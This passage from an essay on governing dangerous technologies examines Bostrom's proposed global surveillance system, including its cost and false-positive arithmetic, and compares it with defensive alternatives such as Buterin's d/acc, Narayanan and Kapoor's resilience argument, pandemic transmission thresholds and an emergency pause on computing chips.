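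Most entries in the last column describe equipment or knowledge becoming cheaper, smaller or easier to copy. An enforcer that loses a bottleneck this way can monitor everyone who has the capacity or forbid the research that makes the capacity cheap. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict research because they doubted that anyone could or should monitor ordinary computers. Bostrom describes the other option, monitoring everyone who has the capacity.

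### When there is no bottleneck

Bostrom calls his most extreme system the "High-tech Panopticon", after a design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions (the Orwellian name is deliberate). Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and send suspicious ones to a monitoring station, where an officer could speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People could take the tag off only in places with their own sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not prevent this monitoring, because the cameras would record what people typed and what was on their screens.

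Bostrom writes that the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to 140 dollars per person per year. He does not estimate the actual cost or break the figure down into equipment, data and staff. The percentage depends on how one measures output. When he published in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the bill would have been about 1.1 trillion dollars. That was roughly 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and about 0.8 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. In the very poorest countries, where output per person is only a few hundred dollars a year, 140 dollars would be a large share of that output, so richer countries would have to pay.

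Bostrom thinks the system might save money overall by reducing crime and the cost of courts and prisons. But it is unclear whether the price covers the officers, the police who respond, the sensors in all those buildings, or the people who would check the officers for abuse. It is also unclear from the price what would happen in places without reliable electricity or a network.

The number of officers needed depends heavily on how often the software flags innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the software flagged all of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other people, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each member of the residual. If it made that many mistakes every day and each took an officer ten minutes to clear,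 the stations would need about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. At one mistake per hundred people a day, they would need about 1.7 million.

Bostrom uses the same ratio of a hundred to one when he imagines public opinion after easily made nuclear weapons have destroyed several great cities. He expects that people would then support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He may be right about public opinion, but the software's accuracy would depend on whether preparations for an attack look unusual. A camera on a biologist's chest mostly shows someone moving clear liquids between tubes, whether or not the work is dangerous.

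Bostrom knows that the system faces more serious objections than its cost. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global governance because they are already well known, and that leaving them out doesn't mean they are weak. He does mention that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone, and that people who believed everything was on record might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that things could be done better.

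Limiting the enforcer to a narrow purpose would not protect against these dangers, because they come from the monitoring. It would not leave states free to decide for themselves either. Bostrom argues that if a pathogen could kill billions, even one state's refusal to monitor its citizens would be unacceptable. He compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it were otherwise well governed. An enforcer with only one power could therefore override a country's constitution.

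Waiting until the danger is clear may not work either. Bostrom notes that someone could publish a dangerous method with only hours or days of warning, while such a system would take many years to build. He suggests building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Safeguards could reduce this risk, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. He also mentions a smaller version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. This would be far less intrusive but would miss anyone the authorities had no reason to suspect.

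### Defence as an alternative

The general capacities that help attackers also help people protect themselves. DNA synthesis sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines, and AI models that find software flaws can help fix them. Restricting these capacities would remove some of this protection, so step 5 could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the best-known version of this idea, "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtration, early detection of disease and secure software, because a world where defence is easy needs less central control. Buterin worries about concentration of power at least as much as about attackers. His proposal overlaps with Bostrom's principle of differential technological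 development, but Bostrom regards that principle as one partial measure among several.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that societies should build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on a few companies whose failures could be disastrous. They would place most protection against misuse at the point of attack. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

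Unlike a list, this kind of defence doesn't have to identify the attacker or the method in advance. An air filter removes a virus whether it arose naturally, leaked by accident or was engineered as a weapon. This defence also doesn't require monitoring researchers. Bostrom himself would promote air filtration, surveillance of disease outbreaks and better public health systems.

The amount of defence needed depends on the threat, however. If each infected person would normally infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks only when protective measures cut transmission by more than

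1 − 1/*R*

Keeping an outbreak from growing requires preventing about 67 per cent of transmission if the disease has an *R* of 3, and about 92 per cent if it spreads like measles, with an *R* of about 12. Filters in offices and schools might achieve the lower figure if people spent little time in crowded homes without them. The higher figure would be very difficult to reach, and someone designing a weapon might be able to choose the more contagious kind of disease.

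Slow vaccine development is another weakness. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, when the official worldwide death count was about 1.5 million. Trials and manufacturing caused most of the delay, and faster DNA printers and better AI models would shorten them only partly. A pathogen released in many airports at once would leave less time to respond.

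People also have to install defences, and many don't. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals. An attacker needs only some unprotected targets, so defenders have to reach every hospital, including those in countries that can't afford new equipment.

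Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about speed because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. That may be true of businesses in general, but one early user is enough to create a pathogen. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, much less time than it takes to refit a country's ventilation.

There may be no adequate defence against some weapons, however quickly people work on one. Nobody can protect a city from a nuclear bomb that is already inside it, and Bostrom notes that a world with easy nuclear weapons and no protective technology would remain vulnerable permanently. Nielsen called this case a dominant recipe for ruin. The prospect of defence is therefore a good reason to reject broad controls only where protection can arrive in time.

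In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin sketched a way to cut the world's industrial-scale computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, if defence falls behind. The chips would stop unless international bodies approved their use every week, and each approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could be favoured. The system would need almost no monitoring of what anyone computed, but while active it would stop nearly all industrial-scale computing, whatever its purpose.
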